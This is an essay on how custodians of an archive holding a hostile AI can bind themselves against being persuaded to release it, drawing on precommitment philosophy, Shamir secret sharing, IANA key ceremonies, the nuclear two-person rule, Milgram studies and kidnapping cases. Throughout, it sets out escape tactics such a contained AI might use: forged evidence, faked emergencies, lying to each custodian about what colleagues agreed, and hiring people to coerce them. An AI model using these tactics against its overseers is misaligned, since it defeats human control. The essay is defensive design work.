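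*Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), explains why people bind themselves in advance. They want to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and inconsistency over time, as when someone plans to save and then spends the money on payday. They may remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. A custodian's problem is somewhat different, because an AI could change her beliefs without changing her passions or preferences.

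### The advantage of being unable to yield

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) showed why it can help to be unable to give way. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, so he won't pay it, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling concludes that power over an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself".

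A custodian who cannot open the archive doesn't need to out-argue the AI. Schelling mentions lorries with the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", and says that the time lock on a bank vault serves much the same purpose. Persuading or threatening the driver would gain nothing.

Schelling also describes how an opponent can undo a commitment. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, which only moves the negotiation to that person. Betting with many people would help, because the seller would have to reach them all. An opponent can also argue that the commitment doesn't apply, or make its terms so unclear that nobody can tell whether the other side has kept it. If a custodian had sworn never to connect the archive to a network, an AI might argue that a cable between two machines in the same room isn't a network.

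### The nobleman and his wife

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and says that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

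Parfit gives the wife two possible reasons to refuse her husband, although most people think that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. She might take his change of mind as proof that he can no longer make considered judgements, as with a smoker begging for a cigarette or Ulysses at the mast. Or, if his judgement is sound, she might think that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that this cynical landowner is only his later self and cannot release her. Parfit's reasoning depends on his view that a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can weaken.

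The second reason hardly applies to a custodian who has sincerely changed her mind because of an argument. Unlike the nobleman, who lost his ideals, she still wants what she wanted when she took the job, which is to open the archive if the AI has gone and otherwise to keep it shut. She has only changed her mind about whether it has gone. Colleagues who hold her to her earlier promise must therefore rely on the first reason, that her judgement has become unreliable, although she may be calm, well informed and able to explain herself.

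Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* discusses Reflection, the principle that people should treat their future selves as experts. This is sensible if the future self will have learned more. But van Fraassen (1995), who originated the principle, notes that most of his critics' counterexamples resemble the case of Ulysses, who foresaw a time when his own beliefs would be unreliable. Suppose a custodian expects that an hour with the AI would leave her 95% sure it was harmless, whether it was or not. She shouldn't be 95% sure now, and she has good reason to stop her later self from acting on that belief.

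A custodian's earlier wishes should count if the AI changed her mind, and her later ones should count if she learned something the AI could not have faked. It is hard to tell which has happened. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses had told his crew when he would become unreliable, but an archive's staff might never learn that a colleague's new opinion began with a forged letter. She could be sincere either way, so they would have to ask whether she had met conditions that everyone agreed on beforehand.

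*Parfit and the Russians*, a reply to Parfit, objects that the young man has no right to sign away land that will belong to his later self. This objection is weaker for an archive, because the custodian never owns it. She holds it for the public, so the choice between her earlier and later judgements should depend on which is more likely to serve the public well.

A related but more serious worry is that, after ten years, most of an archive's custodians would be living under restrictions their predecessors chose. Elster once thought of constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip helped change his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. A newcomer who had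 never agreed that her later judgement might be unreliable would probably find it easier to explain the restrictions away, so each custodian should hear the reasons for the rules and personally accept them before she receives a key.

### Keeping a resolution that now looks wrong

The simplest precommitment is a resolution, which Richard Holton defines in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* as an intention meant to withstand contrary inclinations that a person expects to have later. He distinguishes strength of will from stubbornness. Someone who resolves on a whim to go two days without water, and persists when the thirst becomes terrible, is stubborn. A custodian who keeps the archive shut while believing that people are dying without it needs to know whether she is being strong-willed or stubborn.

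Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to keep a resolution that one's present judgement rejects. They often test their views on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would receive the money before the time came to drink the toxin, so by then drinking it would only make her ill. If she foresees this, she will struggle to form the intention and will not get the money.

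Edward McClennen defends "resolute choice", which means adopting the plan that seems best and then sticking to it even if it stops seeming best. He and David Gauthier think a rational person would drink the toxin. In their view, the rational way to deliberate is the one that serves a person best overall, and someone who can be relied on to keep such plans ends up a million dollars richer. Many others find this absurd, because once the money is in the bank there is no reason to drink.

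Holton takes a middle position by separating reconsidering a resolution from revising it. He argues that a resolution gives a person a strong reason not to reopen the question when the expected temptation arrives. If she does reopen it, the resolution becomes only one consideration among many, and in the toxin case she should then change her mind. He adds that refusing to reconsider has to be an ingrained habit, because someone who stops to decide whether to reconsider has already begun to do so.

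A custodian's resolution to ignore the AI's arguments is easier to defend than an intention to drink the toxin. In his review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet points out that someone making an ordinary resolution already thinks that changing her mind later would be a mistake, whereas the toxin drinker knows that changing hers would be correct. The custodian's resolution is of the ordinary kind, because she expects that nearly all the arguments that might persuade her will be false.

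Ginet describes a habit of not reconsidering without new and pertinent information, but a hostile AI would always claim to have some. Holton also allows that a person can give up a resolution without being weak-willed if she becomes convinced that it rested on a false premise, provided that her desires didn't produce the conviction. By this standard, a custodian who believed that the AI had gone could open the archive, with disastrous results, without any failure of will.

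A second resolution not to reconsider the first would not help much either. Liberman (2016) argues in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that whatever tempts a person to abandon an intention will tempt her equally to abandon her intention not to reconsider it. A custodian who sees dying patients as a reason to open the archive will also see them as a reason to reconsider her resolution to keep it closed.

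Plans should yield to evidence, but custodians can accept this and still bind themselves by resolving to reconsider only on grounds they fixed in advance. That doesn't require them to ignore evidence, since anything the AI could easily forge tells them little. Even people who reject resolute choice could endorse such a policy. Its weakness is psychological, because a custodian must apply it when she feels sure that her case is the exception.

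The wording of a custodian's resolution may help a little. Holton (2017) observes in *We don't torture* that moral resolutions usually name a kind of act, such as torture or theft, and examines how they overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces. "I will never connect the archive to a network" leaves less to argue about than a promise to act in the public interest, because an AI could say that the public interest required the custodian to open the archive.

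### Devices that don't depend on willpower

Custodians can also bind themselves with external devices. The table sorts the main kinds by what they do and what the AI would have to change to defeat them.

| Device | What it does | What the AI would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Promise or oath | Makes release feel wrong and puts the custodian's reputation at risk | Her view of what she promised, or of whether this case is an exception |
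| Penalty | Makes release costly to her | Her view of whether release is worth the cost, or the mind of whoever collects the penalty |
| Delay lock | Puts off release for a fixed time | The clock, the people who can shorten the delay, or how long she stays convinced |
| Handing the key to another person | Removes her power to release | The mind of the new holder |
| Automatic destruction on tampering | Removes the option of breaking in | The sensors, unless it wants the archive destroyed, in which case it only has to set them off |

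Penalties work better against temptation than against sincere conviction. A custodian might refuse a £50,000 bribe if she stood to lose a £100,000 bond. But if she believed that opening the archive would save a thousand lives, the bond would come to £100 a life, and a conscientious person would pay it. Oaths have the same problem, because she might think it selfish to keep her word and let those people die.

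Handing the key to someone else avoids this problem, because the custodian's own convictions no longer matter. But the AI will look for whoever holds the key, as the seller could seek out the third party in Schelling's house sale. A friend who keeps someone's cigarettes doesn't face this difficulty, partly because nobody else is trying to get them. Handing over the key helps only if the new holder is harder to find or persuade than the custodian.

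Delay locks and automatic destruction act on the archive itself, so they still work even if every custodian has changed her mind. Delay locks are the safer of the two, though they slow access in a real emergency.

### A thirty-day delay

People already use mild versions of a delay lock in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worker who keeps spending the money she means to save for retirement. She joins a scheme that takes the money from her pay and requires a month's notice before she can leave. Since leaving would not give her money to spend today, a passing wish to spend gives her little reason to leave.

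Suppose the example archive has a lock that opens 30 days after five of the seven custodians vote for it, and any custodian can cancel the opening before then. An AI gets a message past the screeners containing an argument that persuades people only while they remain in contact with the AI. In the worst case, it convinces all seven custodians to vote to open the archive. The screeners then find out how the message got through and block that route.

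The delay stops the archive from opening that night and gives the seven custodians 30 days of silence in which to reconsider the argument. Suppose each custodian has a 60% chance of still being convinced at the end, and will cancel if she isn't. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody cancels is 0.6⁷, or about 3%. Much of this protection comes from letting any one custodian cancel. If the rule instead required five custodians to confirm their votes on the thirtieth day, the chance that at least five were still convinced would be 42%.

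The 60% is a guess, and the assumption that the seven people decide independently matters even more. After a month of discussing little else, they may all change their minds together or not at all, and the risk could then be as high as 60%.

The lock would not protect the custodians if the AI could keep talking to them, and it would protect them less from a lie than from an emotional appeal. A custodian who was falsely told that inspectors had confirmed that the last copy of the AI was destroyed would have no reason to doubt it on the thirtieth day, unless somebody had asked the inspectors in the meantime. On the first day, the custodians should therefore assign somebody to ask them.

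The AI might also try to stop a custodian from cancelling. If silence counts as consent, it can do this by cutting her connection to the lock, without having to persuade her. The lock should therefore open only if each custodian has appeared in person and declined to cancel. However, any one custodian could then stop a genuine recovery, and if each had a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, 30% of genuine recoveries would be lost.

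An AI could also suggest starting the countdown as a precaution, since anyone can cancel it later. A divided group would find this compromise tempting. Custodians should treat a vote to start the countdown as a vote to open the archive, because the archive will open if everyone is too tired or distracted to cancel over the next month.

### Smokers who staked their own money

The best evidence on whether commitment devices change behaviour comes from people trying to control themselves. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial of a contract for smokers who wanted to stop, on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Smokers who signed the contract paid money into a bank account for six months and could not withdraw it. They then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't turn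 up. The average client deposited about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

The trial covered 2,000 smokers, according to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. Even so, the whole group that received the offer, including those who declined, was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to pass a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at stake. Between 8.9% and 14.7% of the comparison group passed, depending on how the researchers counted people who missed the test. If the offer made no difference to those who declined, the 3.4-point estimate implies that about 31 of every 100 signers stopped smoking because of the contract.

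The effect is large for a simple contract, but 66% of the people who signed it failed to quit. Giné and colleagues suggest that some may have been overconfident, while others may have seen the contract as one serious attempt among several. Those who failed had deposited less than those who quit.

J-PAL reports that the smokers who signed tended to be optimistic about quitting and were already avoiding situations that made them want to smoke, while heavy smokers were less likely to sign. Nine in ten clients opened their accounts with the minimum deposit of 50 pesos, about a dollar, though most added to it later. If custodians behaved similarly, those who most needed a restraint might be the most likely to decline it, so an archive should make its precommitment devices a condition of the job.

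Some people readily accept restraints on themselves. Giné and colleagues cite an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. The deadlines improved their work, although the students didn't always choose the best dates.

Many clients in the smoking trial had weekly visits from a bank employee who collected their deposits, and J-PAL says nobody knows how much of the benefit came from those visits rather than from the money. Regular visits from someone who asks how a custodian is keeping to her commitments would be cheap, and may help as much as a fine. Reminders alone had no effect on another group of smokers, who received cards with pictures of diseased lungs and similar harms. A year later, fewer than half remembered the cards and knew where they were.

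All these people were resisting temptation, but nobody was trying to defeat their contracts by telling them that the test was unreliable or that the contract had lapsed. A hostile AI would make equivalent arguments to custodians, so penalties may fail more often than the two times in three seen in the trial. In other respects custodians have an easier task. A smoker has to resist a physical addiction every day and can give in alone within a minute. A custodian is seldom asked to open the archive, and a delay lock would prevent her from opening it at once. The trial is therefore good evidence about fines and pledges but weak evidence about locks.

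### Ways out

If a commitment has any exception, the AI can try to persuade the custodians to use it. Suppose the custodians, worried about hospitals, add a clause that lets five of them waive the 30 days when lives are at risk. In the example, if the AI has convinced all seven that patients are dying, they will use the clause in good faith, and the risk of a false release goes from 3% back to near certainty. The nobleman's document had the same weakness, because it could be revoked with his wife's consent and so held only as long as she refused.

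Custodians can't correct a mistake if the device that binds them has no way out. Without a right to cancel, custodians who discovered on the third day that they had been deceived could only wait for the lock to open. Without any override, they would have to wait the full month even after people they trusted had confirmed in person that the AI was gone.

Designers can at least treat these exits like changes to the archive's rules, making it quick to cancel an opening but harder to shorten the delay than to approve an ordinary opening. Many emergencies don't require custodians to cancel an opening or shorten the delay. If the building catches fire or the mine floods, they need to move the sealed media somewhere safe, and they can have standing permission to do that without any power to read the media.

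## Requiring several custodians to agree

A custodian who isn't sure she can keep her own resolutions can rely on her colleagues if she can't open the archive without them. Under a threshold rule, at least k of n custodians must act together to release or change anything. The example archive requires five of seven. Guards could enforce this by counting the people at the door, but an AI might deceive the guards. The rule is stronger if the lock itself can't open with fewer than five custodians.

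### Dividing a secret among seven people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir, a cryptographer, showed how to do the same job by giving each person a single number.

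In the simplest case, any two of three custodians can recover a secret. Suppose the secret is 5. Whoever sets up the system picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. Each custodian receives one of the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can redraw it and read the secret off at x = 0. A custodian on her own has only one point, and a line through that point can have any height at x = 0.

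To require five custodians, the system can use a polynomial of degree four, q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴, because five is the smallest number of points that determines it. The secret is s, the other coefficients are random, and custodian number i receives the share q(i). In general, a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1.

With ordinary arithmetic, a share can still reveal a little about the secret. If the custodian who holds 8 knows that the slope is a positive whole number, she can tell that the secret is less than 8. Shamir therefore uses arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number p, as hours wrap round on a clock, with p larger than both the secret and the number of custodians. Suppose an AI obtains four of the five shares it needs. For every possible secret from 0 to p − 1, exactly one polynomial fits that secret and the four shares, and all these polynomials are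 equally likely. The AI therefore knows no more about the secret than it did with no shares, and greater intelligence or a faster computer would not help.

Custodians can also replace their shares without changing the secret, by choosing new random coefficients. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so an AI that obtained two shares one year and three the next couldn't recover the secret if the custodians had replaced their shares in between. Shamir also describes giving a company's president more shares than other executives. An archive should avoid this, because if the director held three shares, the AI would need to persuade only the director and two others instead of five people.

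An archive could sign its software with a key divided among several custodians. This would be more useful than dividing an encryption key, since encrypting the archive's contents would only create another way to lose them. In Shamir's example, a company signs its cheques digitally with a machine that reads the cards of any three executives, forms the signature key from them, signs the cheque and destroys the key. An archive's machine could require five custodians' cards to sign each new set of software, and people rebuilding computers would reject any set without a valid signature. One deceived technician could then no longer add a file unnoticed. However, the machine briefly holds the complete key, so an AI that had altered the machine could keep a copy.

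Secret sharing does less to prevent reconnection, because a technician can plug in a cable without knowing any secret. Also, five custodians who have believed a lie can combine their shares as easily as five who are right.

### One argument that works on everyone

Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of the seven custodians, independently of the others. The chance that exactly five give in is 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7², or 2.50%. Adding 0.36% for exactly six and 0.02% for all seven gives a risk of about 2.9%. Requiring five custodians to agree therefore cuts the risk to about a tenth of the 30% risk with a single custodian.

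Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has found one argument that works on everybody. To keep each custodian's overall chance of giving in at 30%, her chance without such an argument must fall to 22.2%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3. The chance that at least five give in is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0076, or about 10.7%. No individual custodian is easier to persuade, but the risk to the archive has nearly quadrupled. This is correlated failure, in which several custodians fail together because the same argument, lie or threat works on all of them.

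The table shows the risk of a false release under different rules. Each custodian has a 30% chance of giving in throughout.

| Custodians who must agree | No shared argument | 5% chance of a shared argument | 10% chance of a shared argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two of two | 9.0% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| Five of seven | 2.9% | 6.5% | 10.7% |
| Seven of seven | 0.02% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
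| Fifteen of 21 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

If custodians fail independently, tripling their number from seven to 21 makes the archive hundreds of times as safe. But if there is a 10% chance that the same argument would work on all of them, tripling their number reduces the risk only from 10.7% to 10.0%. Halving that chance reduces the risk much more, even with only seven custodians. IANA's figure of one in a million for collusion over the internet's root key also depends on its trusted people being dishonest independently of one another. The RAND claim that a chain of several people leaves an AI almost no chance depends on independence too.

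These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often custodians fail together. An archive could look for shared weaknesses by running drills in which all seven custodians receive the same false request. If each custodian failed 30% of drills independently of the others, five or more would fail the same drill about 3% of the time. Detecting a higher rate would take hundreds of drills, so several institutions would probably have to pool their results.

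### Choosing people who would fail differently

The custodians should differ in whatever an AI might exploit. If they live in different countries, a forged news broadcast or a corrupted ministry is less likely to influence them all. If they work for different employers, no manager can instruct more than one of them. Different training also helps, because an argument that convinces software engineers might not convince a judge, although the judge may then defer to the engineers.

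The custodians should also not all rely on the same news service, telephone system or AI assistant. They should act on different evidence too. For example, one might visit a data centre, another might question the inspectors and a third might examine the electricity records.

The best-documented attempt to spread trust in this way protects the internet's root signing key. IANA keeps the key at two sites, in California and Virginia, each with its own seven crypto officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists these 14 officers, along with seven people who hold recovery shares and 12 in reserve. The 21 people in active roles are all outsiders and come from 17 countries.

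But IANA recruits all its custodians from one technical community. They probably follow many of the same discussions, and a false report of a flaw in the root software might convince a Chilean engineer as easily as a Sri Lankan one. Three of the seven recovery shares have also had the same holders since 2010, which would give an AI plenty of time to get to know them. An archive might resist persuasion better if it chose a few custodians from outside computing and limited every custodian's term.

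### A key ceremony

IANA uses the root key in ceremonies, usually four a year. At least three of a site's seven officers must attend, and IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says that IANA tries to have four there in case one can't take part. About ten people fill the other roles. One controller opens the safe that holds the officers' credentials, and another opens the safe that holds the key. A witness records every departure from a written script, an outside auditor attends, and the public can watch online. All the officers' smartcards use the PIN 11223344, which IANA publishes in its key policy, so the protection comes from the locks and the people watching.

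The recovery shares receive less attention. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, their holders travel only in an emergency, and a safe deposit box at a local bank is a good place to keep a share. For the yearly check, each holder typically sends a photograph of the share together with a secret phrase that IANA supplies. A hostile AI that learned the phrase could forge the photograph, so an archive should send somebody to inspect each share in person. Replacing the shares from time to time is also practical. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, IANA reissued the cards in April 2024, when it replaced two of the holders.

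The system had two emergencies in early 2020. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony in California, staff were upgrading the locks when one of the safes would not open, even though they had apparently dialled the right combination. IANA announced the fault the next day in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes how a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and triggered the lock's defences. The ceremony took place four days late.

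Davies, who runs IANA, recalls wondering whether the controller had forgotten the combination, how long a small group in a windowless room would stay civil, and whether the officers would have to fly home before the work was done. A hostile AI could more easily rush people in that state. But three officers were still needed after the safe was opened, and too many people were watching for anyone to exploit the drilling unnoticed. Davies explains that the system mainly guards against undetected access, because IANA can replace a key if it knows someone has gained access to it.

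The threshold rule itself came under more strain during the pandemic, when four officers mailed their keys to staff and watched remotely. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranks four options and requires more senior approval for each step down. IANA's policy committee changed the rules on 6 April, ICANN's board approved the plan ten days later, and the ceremony took place on 23 April. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people were in the building, and they planned to sign enough material for nine months instead of three so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

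Davies notes that all seven people were staff of ICANN or its subsidiary PTI. They also lived in the Los Angeles area. IANA had kept the same number of people but lost most of their independence from one another, because one false instruction from their employer could have reached all of them. Davies calls the worldwide dispersal of roles "your worst enemy" when recovering from a threat of this kind, and an archive whose custodians live far apart would have the same difficulty if flights stopped.

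The ceremonies have continued since 2010, so a threshold rule can survive breakdowns and changes of staff. They provide almost no evidence about whether such a rule can resist persuasion, because there are no known attempts to persuade the key holders.

### The nuclear two-person rule

American nuclear forces use a threshold of two for people who work side by side. The rule is meant to stop anyone acting alone from doing something wrong to a weapon, according to the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). In "no-lone zones", at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Being alone there with the opportunity to tamper with a weapon is a violation, even if the person does nothing. In missile silos, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

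Each member of a two-person team must know the task well enough to notice a wrong step promptly, and must stop it and report it. This would be hard to arrange at an archive. A guard can see a technician plugging in a network cable but can't tell that the file she is loading contains a backdoor. The archive would need two technicians, preferably with different training, to each examine the file before either loaded it.

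The armed forces also restrict who may work together. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and someone inside the zone can't form one with the person controlling its entrance. DoD (2024), the US Department of Defense's instruction on nuclear weapon safety, bars anyone with access to secret information about how to bypass a weapon's safeguards from joining a two-person team that could reach a weapon. By the same reasoning, the technician who maintains the example archive's reading machines should not also hold a key.

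Even these rules allow exceptions when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon, and a hostile AI would try to create or fake such an emergency. DoD also does not present the rules as a guarantee. It defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, and adds that this "does not imply absolute assurance".

### Whether colleagues make refusal easier

The arithmetic so far assumes that custodians decide separately, but in practice they would talk to one another. The best-known evidence on how companions affect compliance comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. Milgram (1963) told volunteers they were helping with memory research and ordered them to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The victim was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram later varied the situation many times, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry,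 2014) collects the results. The table shows how many people continued to 450 volts in the variations most relevant to custodians.

| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with the experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Two fellow participants, both actors, refuse to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two fellow participants urge the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
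| A fellow participant gives the shocks while the volunteer reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| The experimenter leaves recorded orders | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Nobody gives orders, and the volunteer chooses the level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Nobody gives orders, and the lowest of three proposals sets the level, but the other two always propose an increase | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

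Participants were much less likely to obey after seeing two other people refuse. When Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 of the variations together, they found that pressure from companions to disobey was one of eight factors that reliably affected obedience, while pressure from companions to obey was not. A custodian who openly refuses may therefore make it easier for her colleagues to refuse, as well as withholding her own share.

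The result for people who only read the questions is more worrying, because nearly all of them carried on when somebody else pressed the switch. Under a five-of-seven rule, each custodian contributes only part of what opens the archive, and she may feel that the others are deciding. The last row also suggests that people do not always use their power to block something. Any volunteer in that group could have kept the shocks low by proposing a low level, but seven of the 40 followed their companions to the highest level.

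Each of these groups was small, and researchers still disagree about what the experiments measured. *Shock Treatment* disputes that people obeyed blindly, and points to evidence that Nazi officials believed in what they were doing. If belief explains obedience better than submission does, custodians are at greater risk, because an AI would try to give them a cause to believe in. The basic finding has also appeared since the 1960s. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that 36 of 40 people in one group in a Polish version pressed all ten switches, though the last was only 150 volts.

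Milgram's volunteers had reason to think they were hurting someone, and many may have been looking for a reason to stop. A custodian who believes she is saving hospital patients might see a colleague's refusal as an obstacle. Two experiments with nurses come closer to her situation, since the nurses could think they were helping. In 1966 Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a doctor the nurses didn't know phone them and order an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug. Nearly all of the nurses were prepared to give it. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar test with a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues, and most refused.

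Consultation probably helped, but the nurses in the later experiment also knew more about the drug, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much. Hofling's result also means that Milgram's telephone condition offers only limited reassurance. Distance greatly weakened the experimenter's authority, but it did not protect nurses for whom taking a doctor's orders was part of the job. A custodian might likewise see a telephoned request to add a security update as routine.

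Consultation also has a drawback, because custodians who discuss everything may come to share the same mistake. To get some of the benefits of both consultation and independence, each custodian could examine the evidence alone and write down her judgement before hearing anyone else's. The group would then read the judgements aloud and discuss them. This would record early doubts before anyone could argue them away, and a custodian with misgivings might discover that she was not the only one.

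### Several copies of the same weakness

Some people who think no listener is safe doubt that requiring several custodians to agree adds much protection. They think all seven custodians have the same kind of mind, so an AI that understands one of them well enough can persuade the rest and exploit the ways they influence one another. If they are right, nearly every failure in the earlier arithmetic would be a shared one, and the risk under a five-of-seven rule would be close to the full 30%.

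A group also has weaknesses that one person lacks. The AI could tell each custodian that the others had already agreed, or encourage old rivalries until nobody trusted a colleague's warning.

However, the AI would have to keep every approach secret from the other custodians. Suppose it approaches the seven one at a time, has a 30% chance of persuading each, and needs five. If those who resist say nothing, its chance of success is 2.9%, as before. If half of them report the approach, and one report is enough to lock the archive, its chance falls to 1.1%. If all of them report it, the AI must persuade the first five people it approaches, and its chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Lying about colleagues is also risky for the AI, because a custodian who hears that the others have agreed can ask them in person.

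Reporting helps only if at least one custodian resists, so it offers no protection against an argument that works on everyone. If there is a 10% chance that such an argument exists, the risk remains about 10% even when every custodian who resists reports the attempt. The calculation also assumes that the AI learns nothing from one conversation that it can use in the next, which favors the custodians.

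Secret voting could make it harder for the AI to set the custodians against one another. If they put their final votes in a sealed box and a trusted officer announced only whether five had agreed, the AI could not tell who had kept a bargain with it. Custodians would still have to report any approaches openly, as members of a nuclear two-person team must report a colleague's wrong step.

The AI could also abuse the reporting rule by forging evidence that honest custodians were working for it. If every accusation automatically took away a custodian's vote, three false ones would be enough to keep the archive shut. An accusation should instead pause the vote while people from outside the group question both the accuser and the accused in person.

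## Threats, bribes and physical force

The defences described so far assume that a custodian who knows the archive should stay shut will keep it shut. If armed men are holding her son, she may be 99% sure that opening it is wrong and vote to open it anyway. Warnings, training and better evidence would improve custodians' judgement, but neither she nor a custodian who knowingly takes a bribe has misjudged anything.

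A hostile AI could threaten people without robots by hiring humans to do it. According to Loupia's *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d'enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (2026), French police arrested four people in September 2026 on suspicion of ordering kidnappings of cryptocurrency owners. Three of them had allegedly run the network from their prison cells through social media, with help from a woman outside. Much like an AI in a box, the prisoners were confined and could only send messages.

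Containment might shut down the banks and telephone networks an AI would use to hire people, which would make hiring harder. But in a long shutdown, an AI could get more help by offering insulin than by offering cash, and if it still controlled some machines, it could threaten a whole city's water or power.

### Captive families

On the night of 19 December 2004, armed men, some disguised as police officers, went to the homes of Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan, who worked at the Northern Bank's headquarters in Belfast. They took McMullan's wife away, held Ward's family at home, and told the two men to go to work as usual the next day. Ward first carried out a bag of £1 million, apparently as a test. That evening the two men wheeled crates of banknotes past the security staff, saying the crates held rubbish, and loaded them into a van, which made two trips. The gang stole £26.5 million. Ward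 called the police at 11 p.m., after the gang had left his family.

A rule that two employees must act together would not have prevented this robbery, because the gang controlled two. The gang did not need to deceive either man about what he was doing. Police later charged Ward with taking part in the robbery, partly because of a rota change that turned out to be a chance decision by management. Prosecutors offered no evidence at his trial in 2008, and the judge acquitted him. A custodian who expected similar treatment might hide the coercion, so an archive should promise not to punish anyone who yields to a threat and reports it as soon as she safely can.

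In 2009 a gang in Dublin took three hostages, including the girlfriend of Shane Travers, a 24-year-old Bank of Ireland employee, and forced him to remove €7.6 million from the bank. Ireland's justice minister criticised the bank for not following the established protocols for such an attack, so having a protocol evidently does not ensure that frightened people will use it.

People who hold cryptocurrency keys are an even closer parallel to custodians, because a secret held by one person can release something valuable and the release is hard to undo. CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) counts 52 verified physical attacks on such people worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. CertiK, a security company, includes only incidents it could confirm from public sources. It found 33 in France, whereas the French interior minister reported 77.

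In one of the French cases, five men held a couple and their three children for 40 minutes to get an access code, according to Loupia's *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (2026). ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Investors Up Security* describes the kidnapping of David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and his wife. The kidnappers mutilated Balland's hand and demanded a ransom from another co-founder. Attackers who kidnap a custodian may likewise pressure her colleagues to save her.

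Many victims do not give in, or the attack fails for some other reason. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) reports that, according to the analysis company Chainalysis, 67% of attempts led to a payment in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026. Chainalysis thinks the rate fell because attackers in France became more numerous and less careful in choosing targets, so the fall isn't evidence that victims became braver. A hostile AI would probably choose its targets carefully.

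### Bribes, and people who volunteer

Coercion suits an attacker who needs one quick act, such as connecting a cable. An attacker who needs a custodian's help for years, perhaps to slip altered files into each new set of software, would probably do better with a willing accomplice, because a coerced custodian has a strong reason to go to the police.

The record of American spies is consistent with this. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analysed 209 people for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. Coercion was the only or main motive for just five, all of whom began spying before 1980. The table shows how the pattern changed.

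| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Only or main motive was money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Only or main motive was loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Received no payment, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

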